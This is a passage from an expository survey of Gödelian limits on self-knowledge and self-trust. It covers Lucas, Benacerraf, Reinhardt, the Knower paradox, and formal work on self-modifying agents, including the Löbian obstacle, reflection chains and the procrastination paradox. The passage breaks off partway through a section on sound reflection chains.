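If the new commitments concern truth and have no new arithmetical consequences, epistemic stability and implicit commitment can both hold. Nicolai and Mario Piazza develop this idea in their paper on the semantic core, arguing that anyone who accepts S, for whatever reasons, must also accept certain minimal principles about its truth. This "semantic core" consists of Tarski's clauses and the statement that all the non-logical axioms of S are true. If S contains EA, the core proves nothing new in the language of S.

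Beyond the core, a person's commitments depend on their reasons for accepting S. Feferman would extend induction to formulas containing the truth predicate and so obtain reflection principles, but a follower of Isaacson would not, and so is not committed to the claim that every theorem of PA is true.

*Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* (Colclough 2024) explains how this reconciles the two sides. Dean's definitions make epistemic stability and implicit commitment almost contradictory, so Colclough weakens both. Stability now excludes only unprovable statements in the language of S, and the implicit commitment thesis requires only some further commitments, in any language. A person who accepts exactly PA and its semantic core satisfies both conditions. But the weakened thesis no longer supports the tempting argument, which needs Con(S) itself.

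Colclough doubts that the semantic core is the same for everyone. Other extensions of PA are equally plausible as a statement of what a follower of Isaacson accepts, and some of them conflict with the core in that the follower can be committed to the core or to the other extension, but not to both. Enayat's two principles for ZF illustrate this. Each is conservative over ZF but the two together are not, so someone who wants to go no further than ZF can add either but not both.

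In the dissertation, Colclough concludes that these commitments cannot be ordinary justified beliefs. If a person had good enough reasons for each of two theories, we would expect those reasons to support the two theories together. Colclough also rejects Wright's notion of entitlement and proposes a new kind, tied to a person's project, such as keeping PA stable. This lets a follower of Isaacson remain consistent, but it makes the commitment depend on the decision to stop at PA. Someone who has not made that decision has no reason to choose between the two extensions. If they accept both, they may end up with the new arithmetic that the follower of Isaacson wanted to avoid.

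## What a reasoner can know about its own acceptances

Horsten and Brauer both make the case for consistency depend on what a reasoner knows about itself, and premise 2 of the tempting argument also requires such self-knowledge. But a reasoner may have two descriptions of one set of statements, "everything I accept" and "everything that follows from these axioms", without knowing that they describe the same set.

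### One set under two descriptions

Suppose a reasoner accepts that everything it accepts is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can conclude that it does not accept 0 = 1. This is a belief in its own consistency, but the reasoner can derive Con(S) from it only if it also knows that it accepts everything S proves. As Koskensilta noted, a predicativist can therefore hold such a belief without conflict with Gödel's theorem. This is so even if the predicatively provable statements of arithmetic are exactly the theorems of some S.

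Descriptions also matter within arithmetic. In 1960, as *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports, Feferman found a way of describing PA's axioms for which the second incompleteness theorem fails. In its simplest form, a number x meets his description if

x codes an axiom of PA, and no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA with codes up to x.

PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that meet this description. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. Let x be the largest of their codes. Since the axiom with code x meets the description, no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes up to x, which include all the axioms in the proof.

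A cautious person might accept the axioms of PA, taken in order, only as far as they are consistent. If PA is consistent, this person accepts every axiom. For each particular axiom, PA can prove that the person accepts it, because PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. But PA cannot prove that the person accepts all of them, since Con(PA) would follow. The person can be sure that their principles are consistent but cannot say how many of PA's axioms they include.

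Unlike Rosser, who changed what counts as a proof, Feferman changed only what counts as an axiom. Gödel's theorem requires a Σ₁ formula, and Feferman's is not Σ₁ because no finite check can rule out a contradiction.

### Benacerraf's reply to Lucas

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence H that the machine cannot prove, and Lucas claimed that we can see that H is true. Benacerraf objects in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967) that we can see this only if we know that the machine is consistent. The machine can also prove that if it is consistent then H is true, so this conditional gives us no advantage over it.

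Benacerraf then constructs the best argument he can find on Lucas's behalf. Let P contain every sentence that Lucas can prove, together with everything that follows from these sentences by logic. Let W be a set of sentences that a computer can list, given to Lucas by its program. Suppose that

- (a) Lucas can prove that W contains the weak arithmetic Q,
- (b) Lucas can prove that everything in W is also in P, and
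- (c) everything in P is also in W.

A contradiction follows:

1. Nobody can prove a falsehood, so everything in P is true and P is consistent. Lucas can follow this argument, so "P is consistent" is itself in P.
2. By (b), "W is consistent" is in P too, because any part of a consistent set is consistent.
3. Lucas has the program for W and, by (a), knows that W contains enough arithmetic. He can therefore translate "W is consistent" into the arithmetical sentence Con(W), which is then also in P.
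4. By (c), Con(W) is in W. By Gödel's second theorem, W is inconsistent.
5. What Lucas can prove is true, so by (b) everything in W really is in P. P is therefore inconsistent, contrary to step 1.

The argument establishes only that (a), (b) and (c) cannot all hold. Lucas would reject (c) and conclude that he can prove more than any machine, but he may instead be a machine with W's program, provided he cannot prove both (a) and (b) about W. Benacerraf writes that if he is a machine, his nature prevents him from obeying the injunction "KNOW THYSELF".

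Step 3 depends on how Lucas knows W. If he had the machine but couldn't see its program, he might be sure that it was consistent without being able to write down Con(W), because that sentence includes a description of the program.

The argument has the same structure as the tempting one. Assumption (b) is premise 2, step 1 provides premise 3, and (c) is the analyst's claim that W contains everything the reasoner accepts. Benacerraf adds that (c) only has to be true, and Lucas doesn't have to know it or even recognise the machine as himself. If (c) holds for some machine, Lucas cannot prove both (a) and (b) about any copy of it whose program he can read.

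Lucas (1968) replies in *Satan stultified* that he never meant to give a direct proof. He offers instead a way of refuting any specific version of mechanism, once the mechanist has proposed a particular machine. That proposal supplies the program but not a proof of (b), so Lucas has only the mechanist's word that the machine proves nothing he could not prove himself.

Shapiro (2006) points out in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that if an idealised version of a reasoner is machine number e, the reasoner cannot prove this with mathematical certainty but may have very good inductive evidence for it. Gödel took much the same view in his lecture.

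### Machines that know which machine they are

William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that a machine cannot know both that its knowledge is true and which program generates it. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) gives a short proof. A machine here is a set of sentences that a computer can list, and it "knows" the sentences on the list. The language is arithmetic with an added operator K, where Kφ means that the machine knows φ. Like "not", K attaches to a sentence rather than to the sentence's code number, so the diagonal lemma cannot produce a sentence equivalent to the claim that the machine does not know it.

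Alexander assumes that the machine knows the laws of logic and the axioms of PA, that it knows whatever follows by modus ponens from what it knows, and that it knows these facts about itself. He also assumes that everything it knows is true, a property called factivity. The machine may or may not know two further things:

- that it is factive, which means that it knows "if Kφ, then φ" for every φ;
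- its own program, which means that for some particular number e it knows "Kφ if and only if program e lists φ" for every φ.

Suppose it knows both.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ such that φ is true if and only if program e does not list φ.
2. The machine's program is e, so Kφ is true if and only if φ is false.
3. If φ were false, Kφ would be true, and by factivity φ would be true after all. So φ is true.
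4. The machine knows everything used in lines 1 to 3, so it knows φ.
5. Program e therefore lists φ, which by line 1 makes φ false. This contradicts line 3.

If the machine knows its own program, it can replace K with an arithmetical formula, to which the diagonal lemma applies. Line 4 requires the machine to know that it is factive.

A machine can know that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, without knowing its own code, and vice versa. Alexander simplifies an argument that Timothy Carlson developed from earlier work by Stewart Shapiro. He collects his assumptions, including factivity, and the axioms of PA into a theory Σ, and shows that all of Σ is true if we read Kφ as "Σ proves φ". So there is a machine that knows exactly the theorems of Σ, and it knows that it is factive.

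This machine knows that it does not know 0 = 1, because Σ proves "if K(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". By Gödel's theorem, it does not know Con(Σ). Yet it knows 0 = 1 exactly when Σ proves 0 = 1, so ¬K(0 = 1), which it knows, describes the same fact as Con(Σ). The machine is a simple analogue of Koskensilta's predicativist.

A machine can even know that it is a machine. In 2000 Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a machine can know both that it is factive and that some program lists its knowledge, as long as it does not know which program. His proof uses deep results about ordinals.

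Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a machine of the opposite kind. For each number n, there is a theory whose axioms include "Kφ if and only if program n lists φ". A computer can turn n into a program that lists the theorems of this theory. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code, there is an n for which program n itself lists the theorems of the theory for n. The resulting machine knows which program it is. It is factive but does not know that it is. It cannot even know that it does not know 0 = 1, because it could then prove the consistency of a theory it knows to be its own.

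So a machine that satisfies these assumptions cannot both recognise a listable set as what it accepts and accept that everything in that set is true, although the tempting argument requires both.

Knowledge about other machines is less restricted. Alexander reports a result from his dissertation about machines arranged in a well-founded order. Each machine can know the programs of all of them and know that every machine below it is factive. If the order contains an infinite descending sequence, no such machines can also know some basic facts about ordinals.

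### The Knower

Reinhardt's theorem relies on the machine's program to get from K to a formula about code numbers. If K is already a predicate of code numbers, a contradiction follows without any mention of programs. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this result, the paradox of the Knower, in 1960. According to *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox*, it grew out of a puzzle about a teacher who announces an exam that the students will not be able to predict.

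Let K(φ) now mean that the reasoner knows the sentence whose code is that of φ. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, a blog post whose first comments date from December 2025, derives the contradiction roughly as follows:

1. *G if and only if not K(G).* The diagonal lemma provides such a sentence G.
2. *If K(G), then G.* Whatever the reasoner knows is true.
3. *If K(G), then not K(G).* This follows from lines 1 and 2.
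4. *Not K(G).* This follows from line 3, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. *G.* This follows from lines 1 and 4.
6. *The reasoner knows lines 1 and 2.* Line 1 is a theorem of arithmetic, and line 2 is part of what "know" means.
7. *K(G).* G follows by logic from lines 1 and 2, so the reasoner can deduce it from things it knows.

Line 7 contradicts line 4. The derivation does not assume that a computer can list what the reasoner knows, or that the reasoner knows which sentences it knows.

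Line 6 is the least secure. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) observes that the paradox depends on the reasoner knowing factivity, the principle that whatever it knows is true. Some presentations leave this assumption implicit in the rule of necessitation, which allows one to conclude K(φ) after proving φ. If factivity is an axiom, the rule immediately implies that the reasoner knows it.

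Benacerraf found a similar contradiction in an appendix to his paper. Step 1 of the argument he built for Lucas uses the principle that whatever Lucas can prove is true. If "Lucas can prove" is a predicate of code numbers, this principle leads to a contradiction without Gödel's theorem or any assumption about machines. Benacerraf saw that this threatened his own conclusion and left the matter for another paper. Reinhardt's theorem gives the conclusion more secure support, because it treats knowledge as an operator and its assumptions are consistent until we add that the machine knows its program.

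A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the Knower may be a form of the liar paradox, because knowing something partly consists in its being true. If we replace "the reasoner knows φ" with "φ is true and the sky is blue", which also implies φ, there is a sentence G that is true if and only if it is not the case that G is true and the sky is blue. The first five lines prove G. Since G is true, it is not the case that G is true and the sky is blue, so the sky is not blue. Nobody would conclude from this that the concept of blue is defective. Schwarz agreed that paradoxes about knowledge are not too surprising for this reason, but he is more interested in belief, which does not imply truth.

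Richmond Thomason extended the paradox to belief in 1980. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) lists positive introspection among his assumptions, meaning that whenever a reasoner accepts φ, it also accepts that it accepts φ. Let B(φ) mean "the reasoner accepts φ". Suppose the reasoner accepts arithmetic, everything that follows logically from what it accepts, and "if B(φ), then φ" for every φ. Let G be a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner does not accept G.

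Since the reasoner accepts "if B(G), then G", it can repeat lines 1 to 5 with B in place of K, and so it accepts G. By positive introspection, it also accepts B(G). But it accepts that G implies the negation of B(G), so it accepts a contradiction and therefore everything. An introspective reasoner of this kind therefore cannot consistently accept, sentence by sentence, that whatever it accepts is true. The contradiction is among the reasoner's beliefs and not in our description of it, since nothing we assumed requires its beliefs to be true.

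### Schwarz's argument about consistency

Schwarz argues that such a reasoner cannot consistently accept even the weaker claim that its acceptances are consistent. It may not have worked out everything that follows from them, so he defines a wider notion. BC(φ) means that φ follows in PA from sentences the reasoner accepts. Spelled out, there are sentences A₁, …, Aₙ such that B(A₁), …, B(Aₙ) all hold and PA proves "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then φ". The claim that the reasoner's acceptances are consistent with PA is then

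not BC(0 = 1).

Call this sentence C. Schwarz first supposes that a computer can list what the reasoner accepts. BC is then a Σ₁ formula that satisfies the three derivability conditions, so by Löb's theorem C does not follow from the reasoner's acceptances unless they are inconsistent with PA.

This first version also needs an arithmetical formula for B, built from the program that lists the acceptances. If B is instead a new predicate added to the language, BC does not become Σ₁ just because the set B stands for is listable. The argument therefore applies only to a reasoner whose beliefs about its acceptances are beliefs about that program.

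Schwarz's second version does without the list and assumes positive introspection instead. This would cover a reasoner that accepts every true sentence of arithmetic, which no computer could list. D2 holds for BC for the same reason as for Prov. For D3, Schwarz has to show that BC(φ) implies BC(BC(φ)), and he argues like this:

1. Suppose BC(φ). Then the reasoner accepts some sentences A₁, …, Aₙ, and PA proves that they imply φ.
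2. By positive introspection, the reasoner also accepts B(A₁), …, B(Aₙ).
3. PA can verify any PA proof, so it proves that A₁, …, Aₙ imply φ in PA.
4. PA therefore proves that if B(A₁), …, B(Aₙ) all hold, then BC(φ).
5. So BC(φ) follows in PA from sentences the reasoner accepts, which is BC(BC(φ)).

The steps are correct, but step 2 assumes positive introspection, so the argument is a proof in PA plus the general statement "for every sentence x, if I accept x, then I accept that I accept x", rather than in PA alone. Löb's theorem requires the reasoner's own acceptances to imply D3, so the reasoner must accept this general statement. It isn't enough for the statement to be true of the reasoner.

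A simple example shows that the difference matters. Imagine a reasoner that accepts C, B(C), B(B(C)) and so on, and nothing else. It satisfies positive introspection. Its acceptances are also consistent with PA, as we can show by trying out different readings of B:

- If B holds of nothing, C says only that PA is consistent, which is true. So C is consistent with PA.
- If B holds of C alone, then B(C) is true. C is also true, because the previous step showed that no contradiction follows from C in PA. So C and B(C) are together consistent with PA.
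- If B holds of C and B(C), the same reasoning adds B(B(C)), and so on.

A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, so the whole collection is consistent with PA. If we let B hold of exactly the sentences in the collection, all of them are true. The reasoner therefore correctly accepts that its acceptances are consistent. A computer could list these sentences, so the example also confirms that listability alone is not enough for the first version.

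Schwarz's argument works if we also assume that the reasoner accepts the general statement of positive introspection. D1 then holds because, if φ follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, the reasoner also accepts B(A₁), …, B(Aₙ), and BC(φ) follows from these. All three conditions are then met, so accepting C leads to a contradiction. This assumption seems close to what Schwarz intended, since he summarises the result as applying to people who are aware of what they believe.

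A commenter named only as Alexander found a different gap in Schwarz's argument that he could not consistently believe that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" is a statement about a person, while C is a sentence of a formal language. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing C. Ruling out such a person requires assuming that anyone who believes in their own consistency also believes its translation, C. Schwarz conceded the gap on 19 April 2026, but he still suspects a real paradox and already finds it odd that C cannot follow from what the reasoner accepts.

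The same commenter gave a rough argument that people do not believe C in any case. A person has finitely many arithmetical beliefs, so we can define B in arithmetic by listing the codes of those beliefs. Written out in full, C contains all those codes as numerals. The code of a sentence is normally larger than any number the sentence names, so the code of C is larger than the code of anything the person believes. C is therefore not one of their beliefs. The argument relies on a description of the person's beliefs that the person would not recognise, and it does not use provability.

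Schwarz thinks the paradoxes show that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so that no serious philosophical argument should rest on those concepts. Alexander's machines and the reasoner that accepts C suggest the more limited conclusion that a reasoner can coherently believe in its own truthfulness or consistency, but not if it also knows enough general facts about what it accepts.

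### What each repair gives up

Schwarz thinks the easiest way out of the Knower is to deny line 7. On this view, the reasoner knows the premises and follows the proof but does not come to know G. This gives up the principle that people can learn mathematics by deduction. The length of G, which would run to many lines of symbols, might explain why a person could not grasp it, but not why an idealised reasoner could not. Schwarz says that if line 7 is the mistake, Lucas's argument is also in trouble, because it relies on being able to learn things by following proofs.

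Dropping positive introspection blocks the arguments of Thomason and Schwarz. Ahrenbach recommends dropping it after showing that the standard logics of knowledge and belief either assume or imply it. The usual logic of belief, for example, includes both positive introspection and the axiom that beliefs are never contradictory. If the language contains self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for belief, and the reasoner ends up believing a contradiction.

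Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with weaker axioms. In one, a reasoner that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The other requires only that a reasoner that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ. He shows that Löb's theorem for belief does not follow from these axioms by describing a situation in which they hold and the theorem fails. These logics do not guarantee that a reasoner is aware of its own beliefs, which he thinks is realistic for people.

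But Ahrenbach's logics keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, and the Knower paradox does not need introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humans or advanced machines must allow self-referential sentences. If we add a sentence G equivalent to "G is not known", factivity proves G, necessitation then proves that G is known, and the logic is inconsistent. His proof that the axioms are safe does not cover this case, because the situations he considers contain no such sentence. With the axioms for belief alone, a reasoner can accept that its beliefs are consistent, accept every theorem of that logic and use self-referential sentences without contradiction. An argument like the one for C, B(C), B(B(C)) shows this.

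Some reasoners probably cannot drop introspection, either. A reasoner that knows that the sentences it accepts are the theorems of a particular S can check any proof it finds, and PA proves D3 for S. It therefore has positive introspection and can prove that it does. It could avoid this only by not knowing its own principles, in which case premise 2 of the tempting argument fails.

Another repair expresses factivity with a separate truth predicate. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) uses the principle that whatever is known is true, where "known" and "true" are both predicates of sentences. The resulting theory is consistent, and its knowledge predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain it. Getting from "G is known" to G, as in line 2, now requires a principle leading from "G is true" to G, and any theory with a truth predicate has to restrict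 such principles because of the liar paradox. As a result, a reasoner that accepts "what I know is true" can no longer automatically use "if I know φ, then φ" in its own proofs.

Alexander's repair changes line 6. He divides axioms into global ones, which the reasoner knows, and local ones, which are true but may be unknown to it. We may conclude K(φ) from a proof of φ only if the proof uses no local axioms. He shows that a theory with a knowledge predicate is consistent if the axioms of PA, positive introspection and knowledge of what follows by modus ponens are global, while factivity is local. He proves this by reading K(φ) as "φ follows from what the reasoner is given", which makes everything the reasoner knows true. The proof of G in the Knower uses factivity, so G is true but the reasoner does not know it.

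Under this repair, the reasoner can know its own principles, and even its own program, but it cannot know that everything it knows is true. It has positive introspection and knows that it does, so by Löb's theorem it cannot even know that it does not know 0 = 1. Premise 2 of the tempting argument can therefore hold, but premise 3 fails.

The repair does not resolve every related paradox. In the formal version of the surprise examination that Alexander considers, a contradiction remains even if we remove factivity altogether. He also has to change the definition of surprise, so that a student who knows a contradiction counts as surprised by anything.

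The main objection to Alexander's repair is that knowledge implies truth by definition, so anyone who understands the word should know that what they know is true. Alexander replies with a distinction he finds in Gödel's lecture. A mathematician might be convinced that her mathematical knowledge is true, for example on empirical grounds, while denying that she can prove it mathematically. If K means "know by mathematical proof", she can correctly believe that K is factive without knowing it in that sense. This makes Alexander's repair the most convincing of these repairs for a reasoner that accepts only what it can prove. It is less convincing for ordinary knowledge, because people do seem to know that whatever they know is true.

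## Agents that must trust their successors

A reasoner that accepts only what it can prove may know its own program and still be unable to prove that all its conclusions are true. This limits what the reasoner can do if it is also an agent that acts on its conclusions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, study agents that can build other agents or rewrite themselves. They call a design "tiling" if agents of that design approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a tile in a pattern. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where much of the later research also took place.

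### Acting only on proofs

In a simplified version of their model, the agent reasons in a theory S that contains PA and can describe the agent's surroundings. A sentence G describes its goal. The agent performs an action b only if it has proved in S

if b, then G.

The agent can build a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat even leaving one's program unchanged as a choice of successor, because the agent still has to consider what a later version of itself will do.

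The model requires the agent to reason in general terms and prove that G holds whatever the successor does, rather than predict the successor's exact action and check it. A successor is useful because it may find proofs the agent has not found, and an agent that could predict everything the successor does would hardly need one.

Real agents do not work like this. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use logic whenever it wanted to be very confident about a future version of itself.

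### The Löbian obstacle

Write φ(b) for "if b, then G", and suppose that nothing goes wrong if the successor finds no proof and does nothing. The agent reads the successor's program and tries to reason as follows:

1. The successor does b only if it has found a proof of φ(b) in S.
2. For every b, if φ(b) is provable in S, then φ(b).
3. So for every b, if the successor does b, then φ(b).
4. So whatever the successor does, G.

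The agent gets line 1 from the program. Line 2 is uniform reflection for S, applied to the formula φ. Suppose S proved line 2. If S also proved "for every b, φ(b)", it would prove each φ(b), and by line 2 each φ(b) would be true. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "for every b, φ(b)" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, S then proves "for every b, φ(b)", which means that every available action achieves the goal. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent can prove line 2 only if it can also prove that every action achieves the goal, in which case it doesn't need line 2.

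In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent has a default action, and a component that it does not fully trust may suggest a different one, together with a proof in S that it is at least as good. The agent takes the suggestion only if the proof is valid. The designers believe that what S proves is true, so they can conclude that the agent will do no worse than its default. They would like the agent to use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design, but the agent can reason only in S, and S does not prove that what it proves is true. If it did, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the successor's default is the worst policy possible.

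The obstacle blocks this argument, but some approvals remain possible. If the successor hands over a proof, the agent can check it and act on it. The agent can also approve a successor if it can show, without relying on the successor's proofs, that the successor's actions are harmless.

### A chain of three agents

A theory can prove reflection for a weaker theory. Let S₀ be PA, let S₁ be PA with uniform reflection for PA, and let S₂ be S₁ with uniform reflection for S₁. Agents 0, 1 and 2 use S₀, S₁ and S₂ respectively, and otherwise follow the same rule.

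Agent 1 considers building agent 0, which does b only if PA proves φ(b). S₁ contains "for every b, if PA proves φ(b), then φ(b)", so agent 1 can complete the argument and build agent 0. Agent 2 can approve agent 1 in the same way, using reflection for S₁. Agent 2 doesn't need to know whether agent 1 will build a successor, because agent 1 will do so only if it has a proof in S₁ that this leads to G, and agent 2 accepts that whatever S₁ proves about an action is true.

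Agent 0 cannot approve a successor that uses PA. It could approve one that uses a fragment PAₙ, since PA proves uniform reflection for each of its fragments, but that successor could only approve an agent that uses a still smaller fragment, and so on until too little arithmetic is left.

The agents also lose some of their abilities with each step down. For example, a machine that computes Goodstein sequences might be required to finish from every starting number. Agent 1 can prove that it will, but Agent 0 can prove this only for one starting number at a time, so it would refuse to switch the machine on.

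Fallenstein and Soares start such a series from ZFC. An agent at level 7 can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop, which they do not find "particularly satisfactory". Starting at an infinite level doesn't help much. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, even the billionth, but it has to choose one, and that number limits how many rewrites can follow. Higher ordinals allow longer chains, but every chain still ends because every descending series of ordinals is finite.

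### Four cases of failed trust

The same weakness appears even when the agent doesn't build another agent. Weaver considers a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A in S. He describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which the machine seems entitled to act but cannot.

Suppose the machine builds an assistant to look for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so it can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. To accept A, it must get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass. Weaver calls this the problem of naturalistic trust.

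The machine may also discover for itself that A is provable. It may even have a method that would provably produce the proof, although the proof is too long for anyone to write out in practice. Weaver calls this case reflective trust. Here the machine cannot rely on its own future reasoning any more than on an assistant's.

We can solve both problems simply by programming the machine so that whenever A permits an action, "A is provable in S" permits it too. This is Parikh's rule applied to actions, so it is safe if S is Σ₁-sound. The machine only skips finding or checking the proof.

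The new permission does not help when the action depends on a general statement, "for every n, A(n)", and the machine has proved only that each A(n) is provable. Weaver calls this reflectively coherent trust. The general statement may have no proof in S, as when A(n) is the statement that n does not code a contradiction. The permission would apply if the machine had proved that the general statement itself was provable, but it has proved something weaker.

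Weaver's remaining case is disjunctive trust, in a form that Cameron Freer suggested. The machine proves "A, or A is provable" without proving either part, and Parikh's rule already failed in this case. Letting the machine also act on "it is provable that A is provable", and so on, doesn't help, because it may not be able to prove any of these sentences either.

The fix does not remove the Löbian obstacle either. When the agent considers a successor, it knows that φ(b) will be provable if the successor does b, but it does not know of any particular action b that φ(b) is provable. The wider permission does not cover this conditional knowledge.

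Building the whole series of permissions into a single self-referential definition would let the agent do anything, safe or not. Under this definition, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if S proves that it is acceptable. The diagonal lemma provides a formula that fits the definition. For any action b, S then proves "if it is provable that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable", because this is part of the definition. By Löb's theorem, S proves that b is acceptable, so the agent may do b.

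Weaver also considers letting the machine ignore every "it is provable that" in a sentence, but rejects the idea. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. If we delete the references to what PA proves, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent. He instead proposes giving the machine a separate notion of what it has a right to assert.

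### A chain that does not run out

The countdown ends because the levels go down. Suppose they went up instead, with each theory Uₙ in an infinite sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … defined as PA with uniform reflection for Uₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular because every theory refers to the next and there is no last one. An agent using U₀ could approve a successor using U₁, which could approve one using U₂, without end.

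Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. Let D be the statement that every Uₙ is inconsistent, and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves D.
2. Every Uₙ contains PA, so every Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By reflection for 0 = 1, every Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, which is D.

PA therefore proves "if D is provable, then D", so by Löb's theorem it proves D. Every Uₙ then proves both that the next theory is consistent and that it is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result. If a computer can list a sequence of theories containing PA, and PA proves that each theory proves the next one consistent, the theories cannot all be consistent.

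Herreshoff's construction avoids this by making sure that PA cannot prove it. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For each formula φ, the theory Uₙ now has the axiom

if ψ(n), then for every x, if φ(x) is provable in Uₙ₊₁, then φ(x).

If ZFC is consistent, a finite check proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so every Uₙ still has full uniform reflection for the next theory. But PA can prove neither that ψ(n) holds for every n, which is Con(ZFC), nor that every ψ(n) is provable, so line 3 is no longer available. No agent in the chain can rule out that trust ends at some distant point; only an outsider who believes that ZFC is consistent can.

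Albert Visser found a closely related sequence, and Łełyk and Walsh's proof that his theories are consistent also works for the theories Uₙ. Reasoning in ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. PA refutes ψ(n), so the special axioms of Uₙ are vacuous and Uₙ has the same theorems as PA. U₀ is then PA with n rounds of uniform reflection, which ZFC proves consistent. So ZFC proves that if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If U₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC would prove that U₀ is inconsistent and therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. The later theories are consistent too, because otherwise U₀ would prove a contradiction.

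But the theories are unsound, though consistent, as Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. Each Uₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZFC) to every Uₙ as an axiom, PA can prove that ψ(n) is available in all the enlarged theories. Each enlarged theory also proves that the next one is consistent. If the next one were inconsistent, Uₙ₊₁ would prove that ZFC is inconsistent, and by reflection ZFC would be inconsistent, contrary to the added axiom. The argument with D therefore shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent, so each Uₙ refutes Con(ZFC).

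This is a serious defect in a theory that guides action. Suppose an agent wants a certain button pressed, and it can build a device that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and presses the button if it finds one. Using Uₙ, the agent can prove that the device will press the button, even though it never will if ZFC is consistent.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe a simpler way to fail, which involves no set theory. An agent's goal is again that a button gets pressed, and it doesn't matter when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. Its rule is to press the button unless it has proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Suppose it also accepts that whatever its later self proves is true. It can then reason as follows:

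1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have proved that it will get pressed later.
3. If I have proved that it will get pressed later, then it will.
4. Either way, the button gets pressed, so I need not press it now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it repeats the same reasoning and does nothing again, so it never presses the button. Each step's conclusion depends on the next step's, without end. With a deadline the reasoning would be harmless, because the agent would have to press the button at the last step and could rely on that at every earlier one.

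Line 3 is the trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out. An agent that uses ZFC cannot get to line 4 this way, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. In the chain of three agents, agents 2 and 1 may both leave the button to their successors, but agent 0 has no successor, so it presses the button.

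The agents don't need to use the same theory for the paradox to arise. Take any sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on that contain PA and that a computer can list, and let agent n use Uₙ. Suppose agent n presses the button exactly when Uₙ does not prove that some later agent will press it. If each theory proves enough reflection for the next, then:

1. Uₙ proves that either agent n + 1 presses the button, or Uₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 will.
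2. By reflection for Uₙ₊₁, Uₙ proves that some agent after n presses the button.
3. So agent n does not press it. This holds for every n, so nobody presses it, and what Uₙ proved is false.

If every agent in an endless series trusts its successor without limit, every agent's theory is therefore unsound, whatever the theories are. The argument also indicates how much trust is too much. Agent n + 1 presses the button if a certain proof does not exist, and no finite check can confirm that it doesn't. The claim that some later agent presses the button is thus a Σ₂ sentence, which has the form "there is an m such that for every k", followed by a checkable condition.

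Pakhomov and Walsh proved the corresponding theorem, which Łełyk and Walsh restate. If a computer can list a sequence of theories that prove no false Σ₂ sentence, then at least one of them does not prove that the next proves no false Σ₂ sentence. For Σ₁ sentences, there are listable sequences in which every theory does prove this about the next. Łełyk and Walsh show that this is also possible for Σ₂ sentences in some sequences too complicated for a computer to list, depending on how each theory describes the next. An agent that has to write its successor's program could not use those sequences.

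### A sound chain for goals of safety

Fallenstein's technical note, which reports work with Paul Christiano, keeps Herreshoff's condition ψ(n) but asks for less trust. Each Uₙ is now PA with a single further axiom:

if ψ(n), then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

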